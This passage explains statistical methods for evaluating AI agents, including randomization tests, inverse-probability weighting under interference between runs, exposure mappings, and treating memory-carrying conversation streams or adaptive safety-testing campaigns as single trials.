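The number of groups limits how strong the experiment's evidence can be. *Randomization tests for peer effects in group formation experiments* (Basse, Ding and colleagues, 2019) develops tests that rely on the random assignment and stay exact with small samples. In a simple version for agents, the evaluator keeps the scores fixed, reassigns the condition labels in every possible way, and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the observed one. With eight groups, four of them sharing an environment, there are 70 possible assignments, so even the most extreme difference in the predicted direction has a one in 70 chance of arising by luck, whether each group contains two runs or 200.

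Some runs may be more likely than others to end up in a particular condition. For example, tasks that need a graphics card may fit on only a few machines, so their runs share machines more often. In *Estimating Average Causal Effects Under General Interference*, Aronow and Samii (2013) correct for this by using the experiment's design to calculate each unit's chance of ending up in each condition, then weighting each result by the inverse of the chance of the condition that occurred. A run that had a one in four chance of its condition therefore counts four times. If a run could never have been in a given condition, the experiment can't estimate that condition's effect on it.

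Their method also needs an "exposure mapping", a rule that turns everyone's assignments into the exposure each unit receives. Two assignments that give a run the same exposure must also give it the same outcome. Counting neighbours would fail this requirement if the interference came from one particular neighbour that used most of the memory. *Causal inference with misspecified exposure mappings* (2021) stresses that Aronow and Samii's theoretical results depend on choosing the right exposures. Evaluators should therefore use their logs to learn how runs affect one another before deciding what to randomise. As with reruns, the comparison would miss the effect of a message on a public website that reached every group.

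### When a stream of runs is the right unit

Separating runs is a mistake when the connection between them is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. Suppose an assistant designed to remember its user succeeds in 60% of first conversations and 80% of later ones, because it has learned the user's preferences. Resetting its memory before each conversation would give a score of 60%, which understates how useful it is to a regular user.

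Under Casheekar and Tangirala's rule for connected runs, 20 simulated users with 30 conversations each count as 20 independent streams, not 600 independent runs. The evaluator can average the scores within each stream and calculate the error bar from the spread of the 20 averages. Showing the success rate at each point in the stream also helps, because an overall average hides whether the assistant improves or accumulates mistakes.

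Pass^k also has to be calculated from whole streams, each starting with a fresh memory. Three successful conversations with one user belong to a single stream, and estimating pass^3 requires three separate streams that each meet the same standard.

Kaur applies a similar rule to safety tests in which an expert adapts each attack to the model's last response. A hundred attempts in one such campaign count as one trial, and an independent repeat must use a different operator or random seed and share no state with the first. A team of agents working in one repository also counts as one trial, so measuring the team's reliability requires several teams, each starting from its own copy of the repository.
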